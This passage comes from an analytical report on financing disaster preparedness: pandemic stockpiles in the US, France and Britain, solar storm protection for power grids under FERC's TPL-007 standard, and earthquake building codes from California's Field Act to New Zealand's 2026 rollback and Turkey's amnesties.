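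Regular funding for the stockpile continued after the lapse, rising from $965 million in fiscal 2023 to $1 billion in 2026, although the White House had proposed abolishing some of ASPR's programmes and moving others elsewhere. Congress was paying for programmes whose legal authority it had allowed to lapse, the reverse of NASA's asteroid search, which it had ordered but not funded. Trahan's office says the lapse has created uncertainty for health agencies and their suppliers. That is plausible, since a firm deciding whether to develop a vaccine cares about the next ten years rather than the next one.

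The president's fiscal 2027 request would keep the stockpile's funding roughly level, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights*. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the last of its bills for the year on 16 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began, and the agencies are still working under stopgap funding.

In July 2026 ASPR published a plan estimating that several agencies need $53.3 billion for medical preparedness over fiscal 2027 to 2029, compared with about $20 billion if funding stays flat. According to *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*, a news report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, the stockpile would get $2.1 billion in 2027, about twice its present budget. Most of the overall increase would go to BARDA.

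Agencies that estimate their own needs have an incentive to estimate high. The head of ASPR states in the agency's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) that the budget's figures reflect assessed need and do not replace the president's request. Congress can read both numbers but only has to act on the smaller one. The expert panel is working again and its leaders meet regularly, according to ASPR's *The PHEMCE Ensures Effective Medical Countermeasure Coordination* (2026).

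### France gave its stockpile to a separate agency

France tried to protect its stockpile by taking it out of the health ministry's ordinary administration. A March 2007 law created an agency, EPRUS, to buy and manage emergency medical supplies with money from the state and the national health insurance system. By the 2009 pandemic, the country held well over a billion masks.

The 2009 H1N1 pandemic turned out to be mild. The French government had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but only about 6 million people were vaccinated, and critics accused ministers of wasting money. Annual funding for EPRUS, the agency that managed the national stockpile, fell from about €280 million in 2007 to about €26 million in 2015, partly because the early budgets had paid for building up the stock. In 2013 the government also made hospitals and other employers responsible for their own FFP2 masks, the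 European equivalent of the N95, and many did not keep enough.

In 2016 the French government merged EPRUS, its health emergency agency, into a new national public health agency. Two years later, tests found that most of the surgical masks left in the national stockpile were too old to use. The ministry destroyed hundreds of millions and ordered replacements for only a fraction of them. A Senate inquiry reported in December 2020 that the stock of surgical masks had fallen from 754 million at the end of 2017 to about 100 million at the end of 2019.

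Most of the loss came over more than one budget, as officials tested old masks, threw them away and did not replace them. The merger is an unlikely cause, because the cuts had begun years before it. EPRUS had its own name and staff, but it had no independent income and bought what the ministry told it to buy.

### Britain prepared for influenza

Britain still had a large stockpile in January 2020, but planners had designed it for influenza, which they had assumed since 2011 would cause the next pandemic. It contained antiviral drugs, antibiotics and protective equipment but no gowns, although in June 2019 the government's scientific advisers on respiratory viruses had recommended adding them.

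The UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report, published in July 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The government had relied on a single strategy from 2011 and never properly updated it. That strategy focused mainly on coping with large numbers of sick and dying people, with little on stopping the spread. The inquiry also found that preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from pandemic planning, much as fear of terrorism drew US funding away from flood preparedness after 2001.

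More money would have helped Britain less than it would have helped France, because even with a bigger influenza stockpile Britain would still have lacked gowns and a plan for mass testing. Masks would have been useful against almost any respiratory virus, whereas influenza antivirals did nothing against a coronavirus. When planners cannot agree on which disease is coming, supplies that work against many diseases have an advantage over those that work against one. The American reviews once scored products on this flexibility, but it was only one of five criteria.

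The inquiry recommended a new strategy covering many kinds of pandemic, a national exercise at least every three years, and an independent body to check on preparations. Regular exercises may be the cheapest of these, but they work only if somebody acts on the results. The American exercise of August 2019 revealed the shortage of masks, but too late for anyone to fix it.

### The Pandemic Fund

A national stockpile does not help detect outbreaks in countries without laboratories. In 2022 governments set up the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, to help poorer countries pay for disease surveillance, laboratories and trained health workers. The World Bank and the World Health Organization had estimated that these countries needed about $10.5 billion more a year from abroad. The fund awarded about $885 million in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024, which is about 4 per cent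 of the estimated gap for two years.

The fund's grants last for several years, so a country can hire and train people without waiting for an annual vote. The fund's own income is less secure because it depends on donors' pledges, which it has to renew every few years. It asked for $2 billion for 2025 to 2027, and in 2024 the United States pledged up to $667 million of that, on condition that other donors gave twice as much.

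An American pledge does not bind Congress, which has to approve the money in its annual foreign aid bills. KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026) reports that the Senate committee released its version for fiscal 2027 in November 2026. A budget dispute in Washington can therefore cut off funding for a laboratory in a poorer country, even though the outbreak it would detect could reach the United States within days.

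## Who pays for protection against solar storms?

A government can make power grid owners pay for much of the protection against solar storms, whereas a health ministry that wants masks has to buy them. In the United States, taxpayers fund the satellites and forecasters through annual appropriations. Electricity customers fund the protection of the grid, because federal regulators order its owners to do the work and let them add the cost to bills. Earthquake building codes are the other main example of such a mandate.

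### How a storm reaches a transformer

The Sun sometimes throws out a cloud of charged particles that can reach Earth in 17 to 96 hours. The cloud makes Earth's magnetic field change quickly, which creates a voltage along the ground, measured in volts per kilometre. The voltage is higher near the magnetic poles and over rock that conducts electricity poorly. It drives a slowly changing current through long power lines and the transformers at their ends. Engineers design transformers for current that swings evenly back and forth, and the extra current pushes the iron core past its magnetic limit on one side of each swing. The transformer then heats up, distorts the current it passes on and lowers the voltage of the surrounding grid.

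Quebec sits on rock that conducts electricity poorly, and on 13 March 1989 a solar storm distorted the current in its grid so badly that equipment stabilizing the province's long northern lines shut down automatically. The grid collapsed in about 90 seconds, leaving six million people without power, many of them for nine hours. The same storm wrecked a transformer at a nuclear plant in New Jersey.

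### How likely is another 1859?

The largest solar storm on record, the Carrington event, struck in 1859. Scientists' estimates of the chance of another that large differ widely.

| Estimate | Chance in ten years | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012 | 12% | 1.3% |
| National Academies slides | 6.3% | 0.65% |
| *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, 2017, first method | 10.3% | 1.1% |
| The same study, second method | 3.0% | 0.3% |
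| Moriña, 2019 | 0.46% to 1.88% | 0.05% to 0.19% |
| University of Warwick, 2020 | 6.8% | 0.7% |

The simplest calculation, in slides from the National Academies, is based on one such storm since 1859. With so little evidence, the 95 per cent range for the probability of such a storm runs from under 0.1 per cent to 23 per cent a decade.

The other estimates use the many smaller storms to work out how often a huge one should come, so they depend on how quickly storms become rarer as they get stronger. Scientists measure a storm's strength by how far it weakens the magnetic field near the equator, in nanotesla. Suppose storms of 400 nanotesla are ten times rarer than storms of 200. The physicist Pete Riley assumed a power law, under which each doubling of strength makes storms rarer by the same factor, so storms of 800 would be ten times rarer than storms of 400. *Probability estimation of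 a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (Moriña, 2019) found that the typical wait grows exponentially with strength, so each extra 200 nanotesla would make storms ten times rarer, and storms of 800 would be a hundred times rarer than storms of 400.

In *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (2017), Riley and a colleague fitted two curves to the same kind of record. The power law gave 10.3 per cent, and a curve with a thinner tail gave 3 per cent. Later work has not settled on the low figures. According to EarthSky, a Warwick team used 14 solar cycles of data, rather than the five others had used, and found a 0.7 per cent chance each year. Scientists also disagree about how strong the 1859 storm was. Riley counted anything beyond 850 nanotesla as a Carrington event, while the slides put the threshold at 1,760.

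Ed Oughton of George Mason University and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that such a storm would cost the US economy $1.5 billion to $2 billion a day and cut power to 5.1 million people, according to a CNN report quoted in Slashdot's *Where a Massive Solar Storm Could Take Down the US Power Grid* (2026). Oughton said the blackouts could last hours, days or weeks. Two weeks at the higher daily cost would total $28 billion. Because the storm's probability is deeply uncertain, a budget office's estimate of the expected annual loss from a two-week blackout could range from about $13 million, using Moriña's lowest probability, to about $360 million, using Riley's.

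### Taxpayers pay for the warning

One argument for publicly funded solar forecasting is military. In 1967 a solar storm jammed American early-warning radars, and US leaders suspected the Soviet Union until solar forecasters explained the cause, as Sidder (2026) recounts in *The Economic Costs of Solar Storms*. Another argument is that forecasts are hard to sell, because one warning can serve every grid, airline and satellite operator at once.

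The Space Weather Prediction Center in Colorado issues the official US warnings of solar storms. It belongs to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the country's weather agency, and Congress funds it every year. Its forecasters can see an eruption leave the Sun, but they cannot tell how badly it will disturb Earth's magnetic field until it passes a satellite about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, which leaves 15 to 60 minutes of warning.

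For years this last warning depended on ageing spacecraft. One of the two main satellites, launched in 2015, was out of service from June 2019 to March 2020, and forecasters fell back on one that NASA had launched in 1997. NOAA launched a purpose-built replacement, SWFO-L1, in September 2025. A warning of 30 to 60 minutes is long enough for a grid operator to move power off a threatened line, and Microsoft Research's *Forecasting space weather risks on power grids* (2026) describes a machine learning system that predicts where damage is likely that far ahead of a storm.

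In September 2020 Congress passed the PROSWIFT Act, which divides the work of observing, researching and forecasting solar storms among federal agencies and requires NOAA to maintain baseline observations. Like the 2005 order to find asteroids, the act provided no funding.

The White House's request for fiscal 2026 shows how little such a law protects a budget. It proposed cutting NASA's heliophysics programme, whose research on the Sun supports forecasts, from $805 million to $432 million, and NOAA as a whole by 27 per cent, according to the American Geophysical Union's *Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Update* (2025). It would have cut NOAA's satellite division, which forecasters also rely on, by about 15 per cent. The National Weather Service, which includes the prediction centre, would have received 7 per cent more, partly because the White House wanted to move research programmes into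 it.

Congress has resisted proposed cuts. For heliophysics in 2026, the House committee proposed $625 million and the Senate committee $887 million. The White House again asked for deep NOAA cuts for 2027, and the Senate's draft again rejects them (Gerard, 2026, *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents*). The Senate Appropriations Committee would give NOAA $6.2 billion, almost exactly what it received in 2025, before adjusting for inflation.

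Steady budget totals have not prevented staff losses. Skinner (2026), in *Senate moves to strengthen NOAA forecasting with $2.9 billion proposal*, describes NOAA as still coping with staffing and programme cuts. The bill, which the Senate passed unanimously on 10 November, would shield some forecasting and warning jobs from hiring freezes. The $2.9 billion is the estimated cost over five years, and Congress would still have to appropriate it. The House Science Committee held a hearing on the country's space weather capabilities, *Weathering the Solar Storm* (2026), on 19 November.

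### Electricity customers pay for the grid

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees the US high-voltage grid but cannot write technical standards for it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), an industry-funded body, drafts the standards, and FERC can approve them, reject them or order changes. Grid owners must obey the standards FERC approves.

In Order 779 of May 2013, FERC told NERC to write solar storm standards in two stages. The first, which FERC approved in 2014, requires operators to have procedures for running the grid during a storm. The second, TPL-007, concerns the equipment. FERC approved it in Order 830, published as *Reliability Standard for Transmission System Planned Performance for Geomagnetic Disturbance Events* (2016). It covers networks with large transformers connected at 200 kilovolts or more, and it works like this:

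1. NERC defines a benchmark storm, meant to be the worst in a hundred years. It produces 8 volts per kilometre on Quebec's rock at a magnetic latitude of 60 degrees. Planners elsewhere multiply that by one factor for latitude and another for local rock. At 50 degrees, roughly New York's magnetic latitude, the first factor is about 0.3. If the rock factor is 0.8, the local test is 8 × 0.3 × 0.8, or about 1.9 volts per kilometre.
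2. At least every five years, planners simulate that storm on their network and check whether voltages hold.
3. They tell each owner how much current would flow through its transformers. The owner has to study the heating of any that would carry 75 amperes or more in each phase.
4. If the network fails the test, the planners have a year to write a corrective plan. The owners then have two years to change their procedures and four to install equipment.
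5. Owners recover the cost through the rates they charge, provided that it was prudent.

PolicyRisk's *Power Grid Braces for Solar Storms in Routine Data Extension* gives the federal estimate of the paperwork cost as about $5 million a year across 1,965 companies and other bodies, or some $2,500 each. To cover that cost, the assessments would have to prevent nearly two-fifths of the expected loss on Moriña's lowest estimate, but only 1.4 per cent on Riley's. New equipment would cost far more, but an owner whose network passes the test does not have to buy any. How much owners spend therefore depends almost entirely on how severe the benchmark is.

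### Is the benchmark too weak?

NERC's drafting team estimated a hundred-year storm from 20 years of measurements, taken in northern Europe between 1993 and 2013. It also averaged the readings over squares 500 kilometres wide, which smooths out local peaks. Two researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory analysed the European data without averaging and found peaks between 8.4 and 16.6 volts per kilometre at eight stations, with a mean of 13.2. Other critics wanted a figure of 20 volts per kilometre. The Los Alamos researchers also thought the latitude factors were too low for severe storms, by a factor of up to two or three in some places, and suggested doubling them.

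NERC and the utilities replied that peaks affect small areas and fade quickly with distance, so applying a peak to a whole region would exaggerate the danger and make customers pay for protection they did not need. David Roodman, who reviewed the evidence in Open Philanthropy's *The risk of geomagnetic storms*, gave them some support. He told FERC that the size of the benchmark was suitably conservative for most of the country, but he wanted planners to simulate many more kinds of storm because real storms have local hot spots.

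FERC approved the benchmark and ordered NERC to stop relying on averaged data alone. It kept the latitude factors but told NERC to research them further. It also wanted more measurements of the currents in transformers. Owners could collect the data without installing their own monitors, although one campaign group put the price of a monitor at only $10,000 to $15,000. FERC (2017) then refused a request to reconsider.

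NERC responded with a second, "supplemental" test storm with a local peak of 12 volts per kilometre. FERC's *Geomagnetic Disturbance Reliability Standard* (2018) proposed accepting it with one exception, and FERC (2018) then ordered NERC to require corrective plans for failures in the second test as well as the first. NERC complied, and also required owners to ask permission for any extension. FERC approved the resulting standard, TPL-007-4, on 19 March 2020 (Electric Reliability Law Blog, *FERC Approves Reliability standard TPL-007-4*, 2020).

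The critics were right about averaging, and their objections made the rule stronger. The second test is still slightly milder than the Los Alamos mean. For most American cities, that gap matters less than the dispute over latitude, because the latitude factor cuts their benchmark by half or more.

The mandate has taken effect slowly. The first assessments were due in January 2023, nearly ten years after Order 779, and an owner that needs new equipment may have until 2028 to install it. But FERC tightened the rule twice after 2016, even though no damaging storm had prompted it to. By contrast, spending on pandemic masks fell in quiet years because somebody had to secure the money again each time.

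### Why there is no national transformer reserve

The grid standard does not require owners to keep spare transformers, although FERC had named inventory management in 2013 as one strategy a plan could include. Spares matter because a large transformer can take years to replace. *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), by NIAC, a council that advises the president on infrastructure, reports waits of up to 210 weeks and an 80 per cent rise in prices since the start of the pandemic.

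In the FAST Act, a 2015 transport law, Congress told the Department of Energy to study a national reserve. According to Grid Assurance (2017), the department reported in 2017 that the best approach was to build on what the industry was already doing. Grid Assurance sells utilities access to a shared stock of spares, so it had reason to welcome that conclusion.

The technical argument against a government reserve of spare transformers is sound. A GAO official explained in Federal News Network's *Here’s one step the Energy Department could execute* that utilities bought their transformers over many decades to many different designs, so a generic spare would not fit. A government reserve would need many types, most of which would never be used. Utilities know which designs they share with their neighbours and can pool spares of those designs.

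A utility deciding how many spares to buy considers its own lost sales and repair bills but not the losses of the shops and hospitals it supplies, so it will probably buy too few. Small utilities may not join a pool. In August 2023 GAO reported that the department had ideas for encouraging them to join and for easing supply problems, and recommended that it turn these ideas into plans. Congress could have made the department pay part of the cost of pooled spares, or FERC could have ordered owners to hold spares, but so far utilities still decide how many to buy.

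### Britain's version

Britain divides the bill in much the same way. Taxpayers fund the Met Office's space weather centre, which has issued forecasts around the clock since 2014. Electricity customers pay for work on the grid through charges that the energy regulator, Ofgem, reviews about every five years, so spending on spare equipment does not need a fresh decision each year. The current settlement began in April 2026.

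One company, National Grid, owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, so officials can plan with it directly around an agreed worst-case storm, whereas the United States has nearly 2,000 bodies to supervise and needs a written test. In 2013 the Royal Academy of Engineering estimated that an extreme storm might damage about six large transformers in England and Wales and seven in Scotland, and that repairs would take weeks or months. By then National Grid had enlarged its stock of spares and begun choosing designs that better tolerate the currents storms induce. The British method was quicker, but outsiders can't check it against a published standard.

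### The storms since 2024

On 10 May 2024 the strongest solar storm in two decades reached Earth. NOAA's Space Weather Prediction Center had warned of it the day before, and grid operators used the procedures that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had required since 2014. No large blackout followed, but many American farmers, who were in the middle of planting, lost the satellite signals that steer their tractors.

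The storm was an easy test for the grid. It measured a little over 400 nanotesla, compared with 589 for the March 1989 storm that blacked out Quebec and at least 850, on most estimates, for the 1859 storm. Severe but weaker storms followed in October 2024, November 2025 and January 2026, and NOAA (2026) reported a strong one on 10 October 2026. No storm since the standards took effect has matched the 1989 one. Anna Kelbert, a geophysicist who took no part in Oughton's study, told CNN that the study shows the country is "ill-prepared to face a major magnetic storm".

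A solar storm that causes little damage does little to secure funding. About a year after the May 2024 storm, which caused little damage, the White House asked Congress to cut heliophysics funding by 46 per cent.

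## Why have earthquake building codes lasted?

Earthquake building codes are mandates like the American grid standard, with a much longer record. California has regulated the earthquake resistance of its public schools since 1933, and Japan's present code dates from 1981. The rules in both places could stay in force even if legislators ignored the subject for a decade, because they need no yearly vote and whoever puts up a building pays to comply.

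### Who pays, and when

Earthquake-resistant design usually adds a few per cent or less to the cost of a new building. If a house that sells for $500,000 costs $300,000 to build, a 2 per cent increase in construction costs adds $6,000, or about $36 a month on a 30-year mortgage at 6 per cent interest. The buyer rarely sees this figure. The state pays engineers to write the rules, and permit fees usually cover much of the cost of inspection.

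Unlike a stockpile, a building code adds protection every year that owners replace old buildings with new ones. If they replace 1 per cent of a city's buildings each year, 26 per cent of the original stock will be gone after 30 years, and half after about 70. In a growing city, new buildings make up half of the total sooner.

A code also has few organised opponents, because most of the people who will pay for it have not yet bought the building. Builders can pass on the cost because their competitors face the same rule. Without the rule, they would have little reason to spend the money, since the trade magazine ENR reports that the largest gains from stronger buildings go to tenants rather than developers.

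### The Field Act

An earthquake of about magnitude 6.4 hit Long Beach, California, just before six in the evening on 10 March 1933. It killed about 115 people and destroyed 70 schools, which were almost empty at that hour. On 10 April the governor signed the Field Act, which put the design and construction of public schools under state supervision.

The law passed quickly because others had already begun work on a building code. Olson's *Legislative Politics and Seismic Safety* traces that work to a 1925 earthquake in Santa Barbara. Insurers then raised their rates, building slowed, and the state chamber of commerce began drafting a model code in 1928. Denial of the risk was still strong, and in 1927 a bank president urged the head of the California Institute of Technology to silence two scientists whose warnings were hurting property values.

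Don Field, the assemblyman who proposed the law, wanted a code for all buildings. D. C. Willett, an engineer in the state architect's office, told him the state could not enforce one. Willett argued that schools were different because they were public property, and because people would accept costs for children's safety that they would not accept for their own buildings. His office took a few days to adapt a 1929 law on dams. Architects delayed the bill in the Senate because it would force them to hire structural engineers, but they gave way when newspapers threatened to attack them in headlines. A newspaper representative also got the penalty raised from a misdemeanour to a felony.

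A second law that year, the Riley Act, set weaker requirements for most other buildings and left enforcement to cities and counties. The two laws allow a comparison of strict and ordinary enforcement. The Seismic Safety Commission's *The Field Act and its Relative Effectiveness in Reducing Earthquake Damage* (2009) explains that the design rules for schools and other buildings have come to differ little, and that the main difference is in how compliance is checked. For schools, state engineers review every plan, approved inspectors watch construction continuously, independent laboratories test the materials, and everyone involved files reports under penalty of perjury.

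The commission compared damage as a share of the buildings' value:

| Earthquake | Field Act schools | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Kern County, 1952 | under 1% | 50% for schools older than the act |
| San Fernando, 1971 | 0.16% for Los Angeles schools, nearly all up to standard | 1.8% for buildings across Los Angeles County |
| Coalinga, 1983 | about 3% | about 18% for private buildings |
| Northridge, 1994 | 0.11% for Los Angeles schools | at least 1.3% for buildings across the county |

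Some of these comparisons are biased in the schools' favour. Most of the damaged private buildings in Coalinga were old brick ones, and the 1994 figures come from claims for federal aid. A youth detention centre built in 1965 is a fairer test, because the same architects, engineers and contractors worked on its school buildings under the Field Act and on the rest under ordinary rules. In the 1971 earthquake, the school buildings held up well, while the others suffered major damage.

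No Field Act building collapsed in any of the 15 damaging earthquakes the commission studied. But California has not had an earthquake near magnitude 8 since 1906, so the schools have not yet been through the worst case. The commission did not weigh the act's costs against its benefits. Inspection can also become less strict. NBC Bay Area describes an investigation by the reporting organisation California Watch that found lax state oversight of school construction.

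### Japan's code and the Kobe earthquake

Japan revised its code after a 1978 earthquake near Sendai, and the new rules took effect in June 1981. They require designers to check a building against two levels of shaking. A moderate earthquake, of the kind that will probably occur in the building's lifetime, should cause little damage. A very strong one may ruin the building but must not make it collapse on the people inside.

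An earthquake in Kobe tested the 1981 code in January 1995. It killed more than 6,400 people, most of them in older houses. A government survey found that about 29 per cent of buildings from before the code had collapsed or suffered severe damage, compared with about 8 per cent of newer ones. Among large steel-reinforced concrete buildings in the most violently shaken zone, about half of those built from 1958 to 1970 had collapsed or suffered severe damage, compared with 5 per cent of those built after 1981.

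The 1981 rules account for only part of the improvement. Researchers examined 1,307 of these large buildings in and around Kobe, and all 32 that collapsed dated from before 1972, so an earlier revision had already removed much of the danger. In the nearby city of Nishinomiya, Maki and Hayashi found that the 1970 revision cut the rate of total collapse among engineered buildings, and the 1980 amendment, which took effect in 1981, cut the rate of partial collapse. Older buildings had also had more time to decay.

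Japan's 1981 building code was only 14 years old when the Kobe earthquake struck, and most of the houses in the worst-hit districts were older. Much of the progress since then has come from replacing old houses, and subsidies for strengthening have helped. The housing ministry estimates that the share of Japanese homes meeting the 1981 standard rose from about 75 per cent in 2003 to 87 per cent in 2018. Progress is slower where few people build new homes. Only about half the homes in the towns of Suzu and Wajima met the standard before the earthquake of January 2024. Most of the people killed directly by that earthquake died in collapsed houses.

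### Twelve dollars for one

According to the most quoted estimate, from the National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019), adopting up-to-date earthquake codes returns $12 for every $1 of extra cost. The return for all the natural hazards it covers is $11, calculated from the unrounded values of costs of about $1 billion a year and benefits of about $13 billion. Building beyond the code returns $4 for earthquakes, and strengthening utilities and transport links returns $3.

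The ratio depends on the baseline. According to ENR, the institute compared places that have adopted recent codes with places still using codes from the 1990s, so the ratio measures the value of updating a code rather than of having one. A city with no earthquake rules might gain much more from adopting a recent code.

The institute's *Natural Hazard Mitigation Saves* (2018) also converts future savings into today's money at 2.2 per cent a year, while the White House budget office was then asking agencies to use 3 and 7 per cent. If the savings arrive evenly over a building's 75-year life, $1 a year is worth about $37 today at 2.2 per cent, $30 at 3 per cent and $14 at 7 per cent. The benefit-cost ratio of 12 would then fall to about 10 at 3 per cent and a little under 5 at 7 per cent, which still justifies the code.

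Third, these are national averages. The institute warns that the ratios vary from place to place, and a rule that pays well in San Francisco may not pay for itself in Chicago. The publisher of the model codes helped sponsor the study, but the result would hold even if the ratios were considerably exaggerated.

Strengthening existing buildings has the highest return, $13 for every $1 spent. Much of that work is fairly simple, such as bolting wooden houses to their foundations. For large old buildings, though, the whole cost falls at once on a current owner, who can object.

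### California's hospitals

A deadline for old buildings can work. In 1968 California gave school districts until June 1975 to strengthen or abandon schools that predated the Field Act. The legislature later allowed two more years, and by 1977 the districts had dealt with nearly all of them. As public bodies, the districts could raise taxes or borrow, and an earlier law had raised the prospect of personal liability for school board members, but dealing with the old schools still took 44 years from the passage of the act.

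California has had more trouble with hospitals. After a 1971 earthquake, it required new hospitals to be strong enough to keep operating through a disaster. After the 1994 Northridge earthquake, it extended the requirement to existing hospitals in two stages. By 2008, their buildings had to be able to survive an earthquake without collapsing, and by 2030 they had to be able to keep operating after one. The state later pushed the first deadline back to 2013 for many buildings and then to 2020 for some. *Changes to Seismic Safety Law*, from HCAI, the state department that regulates hospital buildings, describes the 2007 law that allowed the 2020 extension.

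About 20 hospitals had still not met the first standard in 2024, according to KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions*. The California Hospital Association's *2030 Seismic Requirements* gives mid-2026 as the date by which all would comply, 18 years after the original deadline. Despite the long delays, the mandate eventually got most of the work done.

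The second standard is much harder to meet. In 2024, 674 buildings at 251 hospitals did not meet it. A RAND study funded by the hospital association estimated that meeting it would cost $34 billion to $143 billion, with an average of more than $92 million a building. The main state grant for small and rural hospitals provides only $2 million to $3 million a year, although a tax on health insurers added a one-time $50 million.

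Nurses' unions reply that hospitals have had 30 years and that many are profitable. California's hospitals made $3.2 billion in the first quarter of 2024, but the bottom quarter of hospitals had a loss margin of 5 per cent while the top quarter had a profit margin of 13 per cent. That gap supports treating hospitals differently, as Governor Gavin Newsom did. In September 2024 he vetoed a bill to let any hospital apply for up to five more years. He signed one that lets small, rural and struggling hospitals apply for up to three if they submit a plan with milestones.

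The state's deadlines are hard to enforce because a hospital building that misses one must close, and a closed hospital is no more useful after an earthquake than a damaged one. Hospital owners know that a governor will hesitate to close them, so they have reason to ask for an extension of each deadline.

### New Zealand's reversal

An earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand, killed 185 people in February 2011, most of them in two concrete buildings that collapsed. In 2016 Parliament gave owners of dangerous old buildings across the country between 7.5 and 35 years, depending on the building and the local hazard, to deal with any that scored below about a third of the standard for a new building. The law passed by 120 votes to 1. ACT, a small party that favours light regulation, cast the only vote against.

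The *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2025) from MBIE, the business ministry, reports that by 2025 councils had identified about 8,100 earthquake-prone buildings and about 1,500 had come off the list. About 500 of those came off because a new assessment found them strong enough. Wellington's council estimated that at least 63 per cent of its listed buildings were at risk of missing deadlines in 2025 and 2027.

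Councils could seek fines or do the work themselves and bill the owner, but they considered these powers unworkable. Wellington's council went to court in 2019 for permission to strengthen two heritage buildings and won on appeal in 2021, but then decided the work would cost too much. Fire damaged one building so badly that it had to be demolished, and the other is derelict.

In November 2024 New Zealand's Parliament extended the deadlines for fixing earthquake-prone buildings by four years, according to MBIE's *Remediation deadline relief for earthquake-prone building owners* (2024). The government announced a wider rollback in September 2025, and Parliament passed it unanimously on 18 September 2026, as Xinhua's *New Zealand reforms earthquake-prone building rules* (2026) reported. The law removes about half the listed buildings from the system, including all those in Auckland. Most of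 its other provisions start on 1 July 2027, according to the New Zealand Government's *Govt delivers earthquake-prone building reforms* (2026). MBIE's *Earthquake-prone building system changes announced* (2025) estimates that only about 80 buildings will need a full retrofit.

Part of this was a sensible correction. About a third of the listed buildings had been added through a route that Parliament meant for rare cases, and many of those posed little risk. Engineers had tended to overstate the danger to protect themselves from liability. The ministry also estimates that the cost to owners will fall from NZ$10.9 billion to NZ$2.7 billion, which makes owners more likely to do the remaining work.

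The new rules raise the modelled risk to life by 30 per cent compared with full compliance under the old ones, though the ministry points out that full compliance was never likely. The ministry also estimated how much damage each set of rules would prevent if a major earthquake struck every region at once: NZ$181 billion under the old rules and about NZ$75 billion under the new. That scenario is impossible, but it allows a rough comparison of costs and benefits. The abandoned work would have cost NZ$8.2 billion and prevented NZ$106 billion of damage, so it was worth doing for a building with more than about an 8 per cent chance of meeting such an earthquake in its remaining life. Buildings in Wellington, which sits on active faults, probably exceed that threshold, while those in Auckland almost certainly do not. Beca, the consultancy that did the modelling, warned that it had worked under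 severe time pressure.

Money was the main obstacle to strengthening buildings. MBIE's *Earthquake-prone building system and seismic risk management review* (2025) calls New Zealand unusual in relying on compulsory strengthening or demolition, while other countries also use subsidies, phased deadlines and public disclosure. New Zealand charges a levy on home insurance, but mainly to pay for repairs after a disaster. In a survey for the ministry, most people thought owners should pay to strengthen their buildings, though half supported spending some tax money on private apartments.

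### Turkey and Chile

Turkey has had modern earthquake rules for new buildings since at least 1998, and rewrote them in 2007 and 2018. In May 2018, a month before a general election, its parliament let owners register buildings that lacked permits or violated them. Owners paid a fee, generally 3 per cent of the property's value, and the state dropped fines and demolition orders. The law required no inspection and left earthquake safety to the owner. The scheme raised billions of lira. Turkey had also collected a special earthquake tax since 1999, but that tax could not make up for selling exemptions from the building code.

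President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said while campaigning in Kahramanmaraş in 2019 that the amnesty had solved the problems of more than 144,000 people in the area. On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and 7.5 struck near the city and killed more than 53,000 people in Turkey. The head of the city planners' chamber in Istanbul estimated that up to 75,000 buildings in the affected region had received amnesties.

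It is unclear how many of those 75,000 buildings fell. Most were already standing in 2018, and officials had seldom demolished illegal buildings before then, so that year's amnesty may itself have caused few of the deaths. The long series of such amnesties probably did more harm, because it led builders to expect forgiveness. Inspection was also weak, because private firms checked new buildings and, until 2019, builders could in practice choose the firm that checked theirs. In some cities the ground also shook harder than the code had assumed, which would have damaged even well-built blocks.

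Chile, where average incomes were not far from Turkey's, had a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in February 2010. About 525 people died, many of them in the tsunami. Only a few modern tall buildings collapsed, and the worst of these, a new apartment block in Concepción, killed eight people. Chilean law makes the first seller of a building liable for structural defects for ten years, so a developer who skimps on construction may have to pay for the defects.

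The two disasters differed in more than enforcement. Chile's fault broke mostly under the sea, while Turkey's ran close to its cities, and Chilean engineers have long favoured apartment blocks with many solid concrete walls. But Turkey's death toll was about a hundred times higher, and the detention centre in California shows that enforcement alone can make a large difference under the same shaking.

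### Japan plans around a prediction

Building codes work without a predicted earthquake date because builders follow them every year. In 1978 Japan added a second system that depended on predicting when an earthquake would strike. Great earthquakes had ruptured the sea floor south-west of Tokyo in 1707 and 1854, and seismologists feared that a section off the Tokai coast would rupture next. Some believed that instruments could detect the fault starting to slip hours or days before the earthquake.

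The Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act of 1978 set up a procedure based on that belief. The weather agency monitored a dense network of instruments. If the readings were abnormal, a panel of seismologists would meet, and on its advice the prime minister would issue a warning. Trains would stop, schools and banks would close, and people in the most exposed places would evacuate. A 1980 law raised national subsidies for preparedness in the designated area.

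This trigger depended on a sign that nobody had shown would appear, and the prime minister never issued the warning. The earthquakes that killed thousands, at Kobe in 1995 and off the north-east coast in 2011, struck outside the designated area and without any forecast. The subsidies were still useful, since a strengthened school in Shizuoka is safer whether or not anyone predicts the earthquake. But they had favoured one coast, while people elsewhere had reason to think they were safer than they were.

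In September 2017 a government panel concluded that science could not support the kind of predictions the law required. Officials stopped planning around them, though the law remains in force. The weather agency now issues notices when the chance of a great earthquake has temporarily risen. It issued the first in August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. The government asked people to check their supplies and escape routes for a week, and no great earthquake followed.

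### Parkfield, eleven years late

The United States also tested earthquake prediction at Parkfield, a hamlet on California's San Andreas fault. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, an average of 22 years apart. In 1985 USGS scientists forecast the next one for about 1988, with a 95 per cent chance that it would come by the end of 1993.

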